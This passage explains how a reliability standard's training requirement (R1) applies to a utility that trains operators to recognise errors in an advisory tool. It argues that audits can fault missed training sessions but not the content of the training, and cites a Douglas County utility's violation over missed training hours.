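The third utility includes error recognition in its analysis, and its lessons have one objective for operating the advisory and another for noticing the advisory's errors. In a simulator exercise, an instructor leaves line C out of the advisory's data without telling the trainees. The utility has evaluated the programme and kept its records.

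An auditor can't find a utility in violation over the content of this training. An auditor who thinks the exercise allows too much time or includes too few misleading predictions can only recommend a change, because R1 sets no standard for either. The utility also doesn't have to show that its operators will catch every wrong prediction.

R1 requires the utility to deliver training according to its own programme. The utility could still have trouble if that programme requires all 20 operators to complete the exercise and the attendance log shows that three were on leave and never made it up. A public utility district in Douglas County, Washington, violated PER-002-0 when one operator fell 11.5 hours short of the 80 hours a year that its programme required, even though the programme required more emergency training than the standard did.

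The severity table rates every failure to deliver training under R1 as severe. The third utility could therefore receive a worse rating for three missed sessions than the second would for leaving error recognition out of its lesson. The missed sessions would also be much easier to prove, since the auditor would need only the programme and the log.
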